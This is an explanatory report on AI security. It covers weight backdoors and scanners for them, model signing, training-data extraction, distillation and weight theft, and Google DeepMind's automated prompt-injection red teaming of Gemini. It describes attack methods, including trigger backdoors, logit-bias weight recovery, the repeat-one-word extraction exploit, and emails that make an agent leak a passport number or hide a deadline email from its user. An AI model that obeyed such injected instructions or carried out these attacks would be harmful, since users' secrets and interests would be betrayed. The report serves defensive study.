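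A safe file format does not protect against a backdoor in the weights, because weights are only numbers, not executable code. Such backdoors are also cheap to make. TechNews' *AI 投毒成本低到嚇人* (2026) reports that Katie Paxton-Fear, a security lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University, poisoned a freely downloadable model in about an hour for less than $100. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, several of whom belong to Microsoft's AI red team, warned in *Trained to betray* (November 2026) that poisoned datasets and model files could make coding agents run an attacker's code.

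Malware scanners can look for code in a file, but finding a backdoor in the weights is harder because the model behaves normally until it sees the trigger. Microsoft (2026) has built a scanner that uses three clues:

- The model pays attention to the trigger almost independently of the rest of the prompt, and its answer becomes unusually predictable.
- It tends to memorise the examples that planted the backdoor, and can be made to repeat them.
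- Part of the trigger is often enough to set it off, so a search doesn't have to find the exact wording.

Microsoft reports that the scanner worked on models of up to 14 billion parameters with few false alarms. The scanner needs the model's files, so customers who can reach a model only through an online service can't use it. It works best when the trigger always produces the same answer, as "Serendipity" does. A backdoor that made an assistant write subtly insecure code that differed each time would be harder to find.

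### Signatures and provenance records

Google has worked on a different part of the problem, showing where a model came from. In October 2023 it linked SAIF's first element to protecting the supply of models and data from tampering and poisoning. Its main contribution since then is a tool for signing models. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced the first full version, released in April 2025 through the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group. Mihai Maruseac works on Google's open-source security team, and the project's other leaders came from Nvidia and the security company HiddenLayer.

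Signing works in three steps:

1. The developer's software calculates a hash of the finished model.
2. The developer signs the hash, which ties it to a verified identity, such as the developer's account.
3. Before using the model, the recipient calculates the hash again and checks it and the signature against the identity they expect.

If a student had added a few rounds of training to a signed essay grader, the hash would have changed and the check would have failed. The check works for any file format and any size of model, but it helps only if somebody runs it. Carlini and colleagues found that two of the datasets they studied already had hashes, but most of the download programs ignored them.

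A signature also can't show that the developers trained the model on good data. If the student had poisoned the essays instead, the developers would have signed the poisoned model, and it would have passed every later check.

Provenance records are meant to fill this gap by listing the data and software behind a model. SLSA, a widely used scheme, sets out controls against tampering while software is being built. According to the programme of SciPy (2025), a conference on scientific computing, Maruseac's team wants to combine provenance records with signatures, so that a company could find which of its models were trained on a dataset it now knows to be poisoned. Without these records, a company might have to investigate or retrain all its models, though the records help only after someone has discovered the poisoning.

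Attackers can also steal the credentials used to sign software. NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case* describes a worm called Miasma, which descends from one first used by UNC6780, also known as TeamPCP. In June 2026 the attackers hijacked a publishing system's credentials and released 32 malicious software packages with valid SLSA records. The packages weren't models, but stolen credentials would also let an attacker release a malicious model with valid records.

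### What locking down access can prevent

Fabian and Crisp's advice to restrict access is sound for anything a company keeps to itself. Both versions of the essay attack require a student to edit something that only the developers should be able to change. A company can limit who may change its models and fine-tuning data, require a second person to approve each change, and keep a log. These controls are well understood and take much less work than searching billions of weights for a hidden rule. Banerjee points out that poisoned examples may leave no obvious trace in the finished model, which is another reason to stop them earlier.

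The controls work less well against people with legitimate access. Developers often hire contractors to write fine-tuning examples, and Souly and colleagues note that an attacker could join them. Based on their results, a dishonest contractor would need only a few hundred bad examples, no matter how many honest ones the others wrote. A second reviewer who knew what to look for might catch the bad examples.

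Access controls don't protect data from the open web, because an attacker can change a page before the company collects it. The company can prefer sources it trusts and filter the rest. False alarms matter less here than in email filtering, because the company could mistakenly discard a thousandth of its web text and hardly notice.

A good filter makes poisoning harder without ruling it out, and how much harder depends on the share of poisoned documents it removes. If an attack needs 250 documents and the filter removes 90% of the poison, the attacker has to plant 2,500. If it removes 99%, the attacker has to plant 25,000. A language model could write that many in a day, but placing them on sites the company collects data from would be slow, and 25,000 documents with the same purpose are easier to notice than 250. Even 90% is hard to guarantee, because Hu and colleagues found that their strongest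 poison also looked the most like ordinary writing.

They therefore also recommend sandboxes and human approval of risky commands, which work whatever the trigger is, because the agent still has to take the harmful action. The essay grader has no such action to block, because the best grade is one of its normal answers. Its developers could instead have a teacher mark a sample of the top-graded essays by hand and, if any are terrible, check their vocabulary for a trigger.

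## Attacks that take data or the model itself

Training data extraction recovers text a model has memorised from its training data, and exfiltration steals the model itself. Poisoning and backdoors differ in that they insert something into the model. Attackers can also use prompt injection to steal private data, but this data comes from whatever an assistant can read at that moment, not from what the model has memorised.

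### How a model memorises text

Fabian and Crisp imagine a language model trained on people's emails to finish users' sentences. An attacker types that John Doe has missed a lot of work lately and has not come to the office "because", and the model completes the sentence. If the training emails included some in which John told friends he was unhappy and looking for another job, the model might add that he was interviewing for one.

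The attacker still can't be sure this is true. Job interviews are a common reason for missing work, so a model that had never seen John's emails could have written the same ending. The attacker needs a way to tell whether the model memorized the ending or guessed it.

Training rewards a model for predicting the next token of each training text, and one way to do this well is to memorise the text. A model can memorise a few passages even if it performs about as well on new text as on its training data, because that comparison averages over all the text. Many researchers assumed from this similar performance that large models memorised little.

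Membership inference is the attempt to work out whether a particular text was in a model's training data. The simplest method uses perplexity, a measure of how badly the text surprises the model:

P = exp(−(1/n) Σ log pᵢ)

- n is the number of tokens in the text.
- pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to token i after seeing the tokens before it.

The perplexity is 2 if the model gave every token a probability of 1/2, and 50 if it gave every token 1/50. A low perplexity suggests that the model was trained on the text, but the text may just be easy to predict, like the numbers from 1 to 100.

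Attackers can filter out text that is merely easy to predict by comparing perplexity with a second measure, such as how much an ordinary compression program shrinks the text. "I love you" repeated fifty times has a low perplexity, but it also compresses to almost nothing, so the low perplexity is weak evidence that the text was in the training data. A string of 87 random characters hardly compresses at all, so if it has a low perplexity, it was almost certainly in the training data.

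### The GPT-2 study

Google's 2023 report bases its account of extraction on work by Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*. They attacked GPT-2, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters, partly because its training text came from public web pages and a successful attack would expose nothing secret. They worked in three stages:

1. They had GPT-2 write three sets of 200,000 samples, each 256 tokens long. For one set, they gave it nothing to start from. For another, they made its first 20 tokens more random to get more variety. For the last, they started each sample with five to ten tokens taken from web pages.
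2. They ranked each set in six ways. One ranking used perplexity alone and another used the lowest perplexity of any 50-token stretch. The others compared GPT-2's score with compression, with two smaller versions of GPT-2, and with its own score on the same text in lower case.
3. From the top 1,000 samples in each of the 18 rankings, they chose 100 and searched the web for matching text. OpenAI then checked the candidates against the training data.

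The 1,800 candidates contained 604 different memorised passages. The ranking method mattered greatly. Ranking by perplexity alone yielded 9 memorised samples per 100 candidates when GPT-2 wrote without a prompt, while ranking by compression yielded 67 per 100 when GPT-2 was prompted with web text.

Most of the passages were harmless, such as news headlines, software licences and error logs. But 46 contained the names of people who were not in the news, and 16 contained private individuals' contact details. One gave a person's full name, postal address, email address, phone number and fax number. GPT-2 had also memorized some text that its owners had since removed from the web.

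Some of the output combined memorized text with made-up details. GPT-2 wrote a news story about a real murder in 2013 but attributed it to someone who died in a nightclub shooting in 2016. Similarly, an attacker who asked about John Doe could get a real secret that belonged to someone else.

Fabian and Crisp overstate the result slightly. They write that the researchers extracted full contact details for "several individuals" even though the data appeared only once in the training set. The paper describes one such person, and it counts how many documents contain the data, not how many times the data appears. Each of nine random strings came from a single document but appeared there between 10 and 311 times. In a separate test with web links from one document, GPT-2 reproduced all ten links that appeared at least 33 times and none of the three that appeared 17 times or fewer. The smallest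 version of GPT-2 reproduced none of the links without extra help.

GPT-2 had probably memorised far more than the 604 passages found, because the researchers checked only 1,800 of 600,000 samples and used simple prompts. The model continued the prompt "3.14159" with 25 correct digits of pi, but continued "pi is 3.14159" with 799. A company that tests its model with a few prompts and finds no leak therefore has little evidence that the model won't leak data.

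### Extraction from newer models

GPT-2 is an older model that only continued text. Chat models are trained further to answer questions and refuse some requests, but this training does not always hide what they have memorised. *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (2025) reviews later research on extracting training data. Carlini and others found that memorisation grows with the size of the model, the number of times a passage appears in training, and the length of the prompt. Nasr and others extracted gigabytes of training data from several language models, and got past ChatGPT's chat training by asking it to repeat one word forever. After a while, it sometimes stopped repeating the word and produced training text instead.

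The 2025 paper studies targeted extraction, in which the attacker wants one particular passage. Carlini and colleagues had taken whatever GPT-2 happened to produce, which shows that a model leaks but does not help an attacker who wants information about a specific person. The newer paper tests whether membership inference can reduce false extractions by picking the true continuation out of many that a model generates. Identifying the true one is most of the difficulty for a targeted attacker, because a false secret may look exactly like a real one.

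### What differential privacy guarantees

Fabian and Crisp blame the leak in their email example on developers who took no steps such as differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one record can affect the result of training. During training, the software caps the influence of each record and adds random noise, so that the same data could produce many slightly different models. The guarantee is:

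Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Here D and D′ are two datasets that differ by one record, M(D) is the model that results from training on D, and S is any set of possible models. The developers choose ε and δ, and smaller values give more privacy. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, adding one of John's emails to the training data can make any outcome at most about 1.11 times as likely. If John wrote 20 emails about his job search, the limit for all of them together is e^(20 × 0.1), or about 7.4, a much weaker guarantee. Developers can treat everything one person wrote as a single record, but that doesn't cover emails in which John's friends may have discussed his plans. Protecting one person's information is harder still on the open web, because nobody knows who wrote each page and the same phone number may appear on several. Carlini and colleagues add that the method slows training and usually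 makes models less accurate, because the noise obscures rare facts as well as private ones.

Simpler measures help but give no guarantee. Developers can remove repeated passages, filter out personal details before training, and block output that matches the training data. Repetition matters most, judging by the web links that GPT-2 reproduced. Removing duplicate pages isn't enough, because those links all came from one page.

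Google's AI Red Team is not allowed to access real customer data, so it is hard for the team to test extraction on a model trained on customers' emails. The team could plant invented secrets, known as canaries, in the training data and then try to extract them. Researchers used canaries before the GPT-2 study. The team could also vary how often each secret appears to find the point at which the model starts to leak it, although Carlini and colleagues warn that artificial secrets may not behave like natural text.

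### Training an imitation on a model's answers

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the answers of another, the teacher. Companies routinely use it to make smaller and cheaper versions of their own models, and Google Cloud sells it as a service. It becomes an attack when someone distills a company's model without permission.

In Fabian and Crisp's example, a company sells access to the best model of its kind through an API, which lets customers' software send questions to the model. A rival opens a website that offers the same service. When a visitor asks something new, the rival passes the question to the original model and stores the question and answer. Once it has enough pairs, it trains its own model on them.

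The scheme is clever because the rival's customers supply realistic questions, and their fees may cover the cost of the answers. To the original company, the traffic looks like that of a successful reseller, because the questions come from real people who want answers. The imitation will mostly be good at whatever those people asked about. Fabian and Crisp say it will "perform very similarly" with enough pairs, but they don't say how many it needs.

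### Recovering part of a model exactly

An imitation of a model has different weights from the original. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) showed in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* that an attacker could also recover some of the original model's weights. Many of the researchers worked at Google DeepMind, and the others at universities and OpenAI.

They attacked the last step of a language model, which gives a score to every token in its vocabulary:

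z = W · g(p)

- g(p) is the list of h numbers that the model has computed from prompt p. Engineers call h the model's width.
- W is the final layer, a table of weights with one row for each token and h columns.
- z is the list of scores, which the model converts into probabilities.

A vocabulary may have 100,000 tokens while h is only a few thousand, so every list of scores is a mixture of the same h patterns. If h were 2, an attacker who had collected two different lists could build every later list from them. In practice, the attacker collects lists until any new one can be built from those already collected, and the number needed to reach that point is h. For Pythia-1.4B, an open model the researchers used as a test, that number was 2,048, the model's true width. The same lists also reveal W, but multiplied by an unknown h × h table.

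Many commercial APIs gave probabilities for only the five most likely tokens, but they also let customers add a bonus to the scores of chosen tokens. The researchers used a large bonus to push four tokens at a time into the top five, compared them with a fifth that stayed the same, and subtracted the bonus. Getting the full list of scores for one prompt this way takes 25,000 queries for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens.

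| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct and asked the researchers not to publish the two for GPT-3.5. To protect the weights, the researchers recovered the final layer only for ada and babbage. They did not attack any Google model because they could get advance permission only from OpenAI, but the API for Google's PaLM 2 had the same weakness.

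The final layer is a small part of a model. In the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA, it has 32,000 × 4,096 weights, about 131 million, or roughly 2% of the total. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extract the layers beneath it and no immediate practical use for the final layer itself. The width is more informative because it gives rivals a clue to the model's size when its maker keeps that secret.

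Google and OpenAI both changed their APIs after the researchers warned them. One simple defence is to let customers use the bonus or see the probabilities, but not both in the same query, which makes the attack about ten times as expensive. That wouldn't deter anyone at ada's prices, but it would raise the estimated cost of attacking the more expensive GPT-3.5 model to around $80,000. Such restrictions don't affect distillation, which needs only the model's ordinary answers.

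### Distillation attempts against Gemini

In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that distillation attempts had increased over the previous year. The attempts came from researchers and private companies around the world.

The group described one campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that targeted Gemini's reasoning, the text the model writes before it answers. Google normally shows users only a summary of this text because a rival could use the full version to train its own model to solve problems. The attackers told Gemini to write its reasoning in the same language as the user's question, apparently hoping it would print the full text. Their prompts covered a wide range of tasks, which suggested to Google that they wanted to copy Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English.

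Google says its systems recognised the attack in real time, lowered the risk and protected the reasoning. It doesn't say how many of the prompts Gemini had answered by then, who sent them, or how many other campaigns it found. It also mentions, but doesn't explain, defences that can make a student model worse. These presumably change the answers that a suspected attacker receives. If so, a false alarm would give a paying customer worse answers.

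Eleven days later, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) described much larger campaigns against its Claude models. Anthropic attributed them to three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and counted over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy legitimate customer could easily exceed. A limit on each account would therefore catch little, so the defender has to notice that thousands of accounts are working together.

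Google calls unauthorised distillation intellectual property theft and a breach of its terms of service. Hultquist (2026), in *Cloud CISO Perspectives*, expects it to spread from the leading AI companies to any businesses that give customers access to a model, and advises them to monitor their APIs for it. For example, a company that supplies banks with a financial analysis model might find a competitor using its API to copy the model. A smaller company may struggle to detect this, since it sees only its own traffic and has no threat intelligence staff to recognise an attack.

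### Stealing the file

A thief who copies the model file gets the exact model without having to train one. In Fabian and Crisp's example, the thief sends a phishing email to an engineer at a competitor and gets into the company's network. From that engineer's computer, the thief moves to the account of someone on the machine-learning team who can open the model, then copies the file to an outside server. Nothing in this attack is specific to AI, and the traditional Red Team could carry out nearly all of it.

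Fabian and Crisp write that "We're already seeing these types of attacks happen", citing a March 2023 news story about LLaMA, whose weights had appeared online. Meta had been sharing the weights with researchers who applied for access, and somebody posted a copy for anyone to download. The leak shows how quickly a model spreads once it is out, but it is not an example of someone stealing a model through phishing.

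The best-documented later case happened at Google and also didn't involve phishing. Linwei Ding joined the company in 2019 as a software engineer and worked on software for its AI data centres. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage And Theft*, Ding uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to a personal Google Cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. During that time, Ding was negotiating to become chief technology officer of a Chinese company, and later founded another. In December 2023, less than two weeks before resigning, Ding downloaded the material to a personal computer.

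The trade secrets described the machines on which Google trains and runs its models:

- the design and workings of its Tensor Processing Units (TPUs, Google's own AI chips) and the systems built from them
- its systems of graphics processors
- the software that lets the chips communicate, and the software that combines thousands of them into a supercomputer
- the SmartNIC, a network card that Google designed for fast communication inside its data centres.

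Tom's Hardware reports that the stolen material included low-level TPU specifications and the chips' internal instruction sets. Prosecutors did not list model weights among it. A rival could have used the material to build a better computer for training models, but would still have had to train them.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*, which sets out the original charges of March 2024, alleges that Ding copied text from Google's files into Apple Notes on a company laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them. This got around Google's software for stopping confidential files from leaving. Ding also allegedly had a colleague scan Ding's badge at a Google building to hide a trip to China.

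A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. The defence had argued that Ding never used, passed on or tried to sell the documents (Bloomberg Government, *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent*, 2026). In August the judge threw out the espionage counts because the evidence did not show that Ding knew or intended that the thefts would benefit China's government (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). The theft convictions stood, and on 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, with restitution of nearly $190,000 (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). Ding is appealing. In October the United States imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities linked to the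 case (Hess, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*, 2026).

The judge called the thefts "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. That should not reassure Google's security team, since the uploads went on for about a year. A red team exercise that started with an ordinary engineer's laptop and its standard apps might have exposed the gap. Google hasn't said whether it ran one.

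The trick would not have worked on the weights of a large model, which are too big to paste into a notes app. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, and sending that over a connection of 100 megabits per second takes almost two days. A company can therefore protect weights by limiting how much data may leave the systems that hold them, but 2,000 pages of text would be too small to exceed such a limit.

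### Comparing the attacks

| | Extracting training data | Imitating a model | Stealing the file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | Permission to query the model | Permission to query it, often through many accounts | A break-in, or an insider who can open the file |
| Cost | Low per query, but most output is useless | The price of the answers, plus training the student | Little money, but skill, time and the risk of prison |
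| Signs for a defender | Strange prompts, or output that matches training data | Large volumes, unusually broad questions, accounts that act together | Odd logins, unusual access to the model, large transfers |
| Main defences | Removing repeats and personal details, differential privacy, output filters | Monitoring, hiding the reasoning, closing accounts, legal action | Few people with access, approval by a second person, limits on outgoing data |

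Defences against theft are the strongest, because a company can keep almost everyone away from the file that holds the model's weights. Distillation is harder to prevent because the company wants to sell access to its API, and a distiller behaves much like a very good customer. The company therefore can't catch more copying without annoying more paying customers. Defences against training-data extraction fall in between, because developers can do most of the work before release but can't easily remove any private data they missed from the finished model.

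Stealing a model can also make other attacks easier. An attacker who has the weights can try to extract training data on their own computers, without query limits or monitoring, and can calculate adversarial examples directly instead of relying on a surrogate model. An imitation is less useful for extracting training data because it learned from the original's answers rather than from that data, but it might make a good surrogate.

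The damage is also hard to reverse. When Google closes a distiller's accounts, the distiller keeps the answers it has already collected, and Meta could not recall LLaMA's weights once strangers had copies.

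## How Google DeepMind attacks Gemini automatically

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, a May 2025 paper by Shi and colleagues at Google DeepMind, gives Google's most detailed published figures on attacks against its own models. It is not a report by the AI Red Team. The figures concern indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the model reads for its user. The paper covers automated red teaming (ART), in which programs and models continuously generate attacks on Gemini. DeepMind runs these attacks against old, current and forthcoming versions of Gemini to see whether a new version resists better than the last.

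Google DeepMind's Security and Privacy Research team protects its models from deliberate attacks. It automated the search for weaknesses because searching by hand is slow and the models change quickly (Google DeepMind, 2025). *Gemini 2.5* (2025), the technical report on that family of models, describes the manual method, in which a person writes an attack, submits it to Gemini, reads the response and revises the wording. In automated red teaming (ART), a computer carries out these steps and can repeat them far more often.

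### The attack under test

In the test, a user has told Gemini something private, such as a passport number, during an ordinary conversation. Gemini can read and send email for the user. The attacker sends the user an email, the user asks Gemini to summarise the latest message, and Gemini fetches it. If the attack works, Gemini then emails the passport number to the attacker.

The attacker chooses the text of the email but can't see the user's conversation or change anything else in it. One email therefore has to work on people who have talked to Gemini about quite different things. In symbols, the attacker looks for the text t that makes this average as large as possible:

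A(t) = E[ Pr( G(c, t) = send(s, a) ) ]

- c is a conversation between a user and Gemini, and s is the secret it contains.
- t is the attacker's text, which Gemini reads in the email.
- G(c, t) is what Gemini does after reading both.
- send(s, a) is a call to the mail tool that sends the secret s to the attacker's address a.
- Pr is the probability that Gemini makes this call.
- E is the average over all the conversations the attacker might run into.

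Suppose one text works 90% of the time in two conversations and never in a third, while another works 70% of the time in each of the three. The first averages 60% and the second 70%, so an attacker who doesn't know which conversation to expect should send the second.

ART searches thoroughly for ways to reach this one goal, but a person has to choose it. A program designed to steal passport numbers by email wouldn't find that a calendar invitation can open a window, as Nassi and colleagues did. For that kind of discovery, Google still uses the human red teams that Gavish describes.

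### Four ways to write the email

Shi and colleagues used four attack generators. Each creates an attack, tests it on Gemini and uses the result to create the next one. The generators differ in what they change and in how much information they use from each result.

- **Actor Critic** uses a second model, the actor, to write the attack in ordinary language. The generator measures how likely Gemini was to make the harmful call and passes this score back to the actor, which revises the text. Over many rounds the text becomes more persuasive.
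- **Beam Search** starts with a blunt request for the secret and adds random tokens to the end. If the new tokens make the harmful call more likely, the generator keeps them, and otherwise it tries different ones. The finished attack may end in what looks like gibberish to a person.
- **Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP)** has an attacking model write several variations of an attempt. The generator rates Gemini's responses, drops the weaker branches and grows new variations from the stronger ones.
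- **Linear Generation** does without the branches. An attacking model writes one attempt after another, building on what it has already tried.

The first two need more access to Gemini than most attackers have. Suppose Gemini makes the harmful call once in 1,000 tries, and a small change in the email's wording raises this to three in 1,000. An outsider who sends each version ten times will almost certainly see only failures. A generator that can read Gemini's probabilities can detect the increase and make further changes of the same kind.

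Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* assumes that a TAP attacker sees only the text Gemini produces. Mehrotra and colleagues designed TAP in 2024 to make models break safety policies, for example by writing hate speech, and Google adapted it for security. Google had to change the scoring because an email containing a passport number isn't offensive in itself. It is harmful only because the user didn't ask for it and the recipient is a stranger.

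### What counts as a success

Shi and colleagues tested the attacks on synthetic conversations with invented secrets. This avoids using real users' data and makes the results easy to check. The researchers know which secret each conversation contains and which address belongs to the attacker, so a program can search Gemini's call to the mail tool for both.

An attack succeeds only if Gemini's tool call sends the correct secret. It fails if Gemini writes that it will send the passport number but never calls the tool, or if Gemini follows the email's instructions but sends the wrong number. The attack success rate (ASR) therefore measures stolen secrets, and it may somewhat understate how often Gemini follows the attacker's instructions.

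The researchers also kept the conversations used to develop an attack separate from those used to score it. Otherwise, a generator could find a text that worked only on its practice cases. If many of the practice users were planning holidays, for example, it might settle on an email posing as a message from an airline, which could score very well in practice but fail on a user asking for help with a tax return. Scoring on held-out cases, which the generator has never seen, shows whether an attack would work on other users.

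The test is harsh in one respect, because every conversation contains a secret worth stealing, unlike many real conversations. It also examines the model without the classifiers, link filters and confirmation requests that surround Gemini in a finished product. A high attack success rate (ASR) shows that the model itself resists attacks poorly, but it doesn't measure how often an attack would succeed in Gmail.

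### Gemini 2.0 without defences

In every setting that Shi and colleagues tested, the attacks succeeded more than 70% of the time against Gemini 2.0 with no added defences. Developing a strong attack cost less than $10.

The low price matters because the attacker pays it only once. Someone who spent $10 on an attack and emailed it to 1,000 people would spend a cent on each. If all of them used an undefended Gemini 2.0 in the way the test assumes, the attack would steal secrets from at least 700. The real number would be much lower, since many recipients would never ask an assistant to read the email, but the attacker would need only one valuable secret to make a profit.

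If a few dollars' worth of computing can find a strong attack, Google can afford to repeat the search for every new version of Gemini and every proposed defence, which it can't do with a team of human experts.

### Fixed and adaptive attacks

Shi and colleagues then added defences. One was spotlighting, in which software marks text from outside sources so that the model can tell it from the user's request. Another was self-reflection, in which the model checks whether an instruction has misled it.

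A tester can try out such a defence in two ways. The easy way is to replay attacks that worked on the undefended model, which are called fixed attacks. The other way is to run the generators again with the defence switched on, so that every score they receive includes its effect. This produces adaptive attacks, which are optimised against that defence.

Suppose a defence deletes any sentence that contains the word "password". A tester who tried it only on old attacks that used the word might report an ASR of zero. An attack generator would soon produce higher-scoring attacks that avoid the word. Real attackers can do the same by hand, so the tester's result is very weak evidence of how safe the defence would be in use.

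The adaptive attacks did at least as well as the fixed ones in 16 of 24 cases. Spotlighting and self-reflection looked promising against fixed attacks but did much worse once the attacks adapted to them. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) cites later research with similar results, in which adaptive attacks easily got past defences with a reported attack success rate of 0%.

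In the other eight cases, the fixed attacks did better, even though an adaptive attacker could always reuse the old text. This is probably because the generators search imperfectly. A good defence can make the harmful call so unlikely that a generator's early attempts all score about the same, and the scores then give little information about how to improve the attack. The generator may stop at a mediocre attack when a better one exists.

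An adaptive test can therefore also make a defence look stronger than it is. It makes sense to report the higher of the two attack success rates, because a real attacker can use whichever attack works. Even that rate is only a lower limit on what an attacker could achieve with a better search or more money.

### Training Gemini on the attacks

Defences placed around a model leave its own behaviour unchanged. Google DeepMind also hardened Gemini itself through adversarial fine-tuning, in four steps:

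1. ART generates effective attacks across many realistic situations.
2. The researchers pair each attack with the answer Gemini should have given. If the user asked for a summary of an email, the right answer is a summary, and Gemini ignores the instruction hidden in the text.
3. They fine-tune Gemini on these pairs.
4. They run the generators again on the hardened model, since old attacks would show only that it had learned the examples.

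The second step has to train Gemini not to carry out instructions it finds in an email, but still to read the email and tell the user about it. A model that refused whenever an email contained an instruction would be useless, because ordinary emails often contain them ("please send me the figures by Friday"). Google DeepMind reports that hardening did not significantly reduce Gemini's performance on normal tasks.

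In the published figures, Gemini 2.5 was the first model family to show a benefit from hardening. The success rate of fixed attacks fell from 92% to 18%, but one adaptive attack still succeeded 94.6% of the time. When the researchers added a warning to the hardened model's prompt, they recorded an attack success rate of 6.2%.

Judging by the first two results, anyone who tested Gemini 2.5 only with last year's attacks would have concluded that Google had solved most of the problem, but an attacker who started afresh could still have stolen nearly every secret. The 6.2% ASR is much more encouraging, and a warning is very easy to add. But the warning is only more text in the prompt, and an attacker can keep searching for wording that outweighs it. Even at that rate, about 62 of every 1,000 users in the position the test describes would have a secret stolen.

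It is hard to say how much of the improvement came from the fine-tuning, because Gemini 2.5 differed from Gemini 2.0 in many other ways, some of which may have helped or hurt. A cleaner experiment would compare the same model with and without this fine-tuning.

### What the "47% reduction" measures

Shi and colleagues summarise the improvement as a 47% reduction in ASR. A reader could easily take this to mean that attacks succeeded about half as often as before. The figure is in fact an average fall in percentage points. The paper has six comparisons between the models, and the falls in ASR add up to 283.4 points:

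283.4 / 6 = 47.2

A reduction in percentage points can differ greatly from the reduction relative to the starting rate. The fall from 92% to 18% is 74 percentage points, but a relative reduction of about 80% (74/92). A fall from 50% to 3% would be 47 points, but a relative reduction of 94%.

A more serious weakness of the average is that attackers don't choose their methods at random. If one attack's success rate falls from 95% to 5% and another's falls from 95% to 91%, the average fall is 47 points, but an attacker who knows both will use the second and still succeed 91% of the time. For somebody deciding whether to let Gemini read their email, the 94.6% success rate of the best adaptive attack is more informative than the average.

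The average is still useful to Google engineers who want to know whether a round of training helped. It changes with progress against any of the attacks, while the worst case might not change for months.

### Why a more capable model may be easier to attack

Shi and colleagues conclude that more capable models aren't always safer. This is partly because a model becomes more useful by getting better at following instructions, including those in a stranger's email. A stronger model is also less likely to misunderstand an elaborate request or call the mail tool without an address, mistakes that can make an attack fail.

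The comparison of older models in *Gemini 2.5* supports this up to a point. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash-Lite, two of the smaller and faster models, resisted Actor Critic and Beam Search better than Gemini 1.5 Flash did. But the report warns that the new models' greater abilities help attackers who use natural-language methods such as TAP, because the models can write better attacks.

This makes the fourth step of hardening, attacking again, more important with each generation. The generators use models to write their attempts, so a search that finds nothing this year may succeed next year with a stronger model. Google can benefit from the same progress, but only if it keeps upgrading its generators as well as Gemini.

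Shi and colleagues also conclude that no single defence is enough and that the realistic aim is to make attacks more expensive. Google DeepMind concedes that no model is completely immune, even after hardening. Raising the cost is a reasonable aim against criminals who want a quick profit, since those who spend $10,000 developing an attack have to steal more than that to make money, but it would do less to stop a government that wants one particular person's secrets.

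### Gemini 3 and Gemini 4

The figures in the May 2025 paper are out of date because Google has replaced the models tested. Newer results are much less precise. Google's *Progress Report* (2026), published in February, calls Gemini 3 the company's most secure model yet and says evaluations found "specific gains" in resisting prompt injections. It gives no ASR and doesn't say whether the attacks were fixed or adaptive, so the gain could be as large as the fall from 92% to 18% or as small as the change an adaptive attacker would have noticed.

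"Most secure" is also a comparison with Google's earlier models. Google DeepMind described Gemini 2.5 in nearly the same words in May 2025, when one of its own attacks could still succeed 94.6% of the time.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) has a section on adversarial robustness that covers jailbreaks in two areas, cybersecurity and chemical and biological harm. Jailbreaks differ from attacks sent through a stranger's email because the user is the attacker, not the victim. A model could resist jailbreaks very well and still follow the instructions in such an email.

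ART continues, and Google describes it as core to its security strategy on the web page *Advancing AI safely and responsibly*, which was still current in November 2026. Google also says there that ART has "significantly" increased Gemini's protection rate against indirect prompt injection. Google DeepMind had made that claim in the same words eighteen months earlier. Outsiders would learn much more from a yearly table of the best adaptive attack's success rate against each new model.

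### A public competition

Outside Google, Dziemian and colleagues ran a three-week public competition on a platform belonging to the security company Gray Swan AI, with $40,000 in prizes. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models from nine developers, and 8,648 succeeded, including some against every model. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the only Google model included, had the highest attack success rate at 8.5%, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest at 0.5%.

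The 41 scenarios covered agents that use tools, write code or operate a computer through its screen. In one, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. A fake marketing message contains instructions for the assistant to mark an email about a critical deadline as read and leave it out of the summary, so that the user misses the deadline.

In most scenarios an attack had to pass two checks. A program confirmed that the agent had taken the harmful action, and a model then checked that the agent's final answer gave the user no hint of this. The second check makes the test more realistic, because few people read the full log of an agent's actions.

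At first sight 8.5% is hard to square with the 94.6% that DeepMind recorded for the same family of models. The two numbers measure different things:

| | Shi and colleagues | Dziemian and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the attack | A program that optimises it over many rounds | Members of the public, with mixed experience |
| What the attacker knows | Not the user's conversation | The whole conversation and the exact action required |
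| What the ASR counts | How often a finished attack works on new cases | Successes as a share of all attempts, including early drafts |
| What counts as success | The secret reaches the attacker | The harmful action, usually also hidden from the user |

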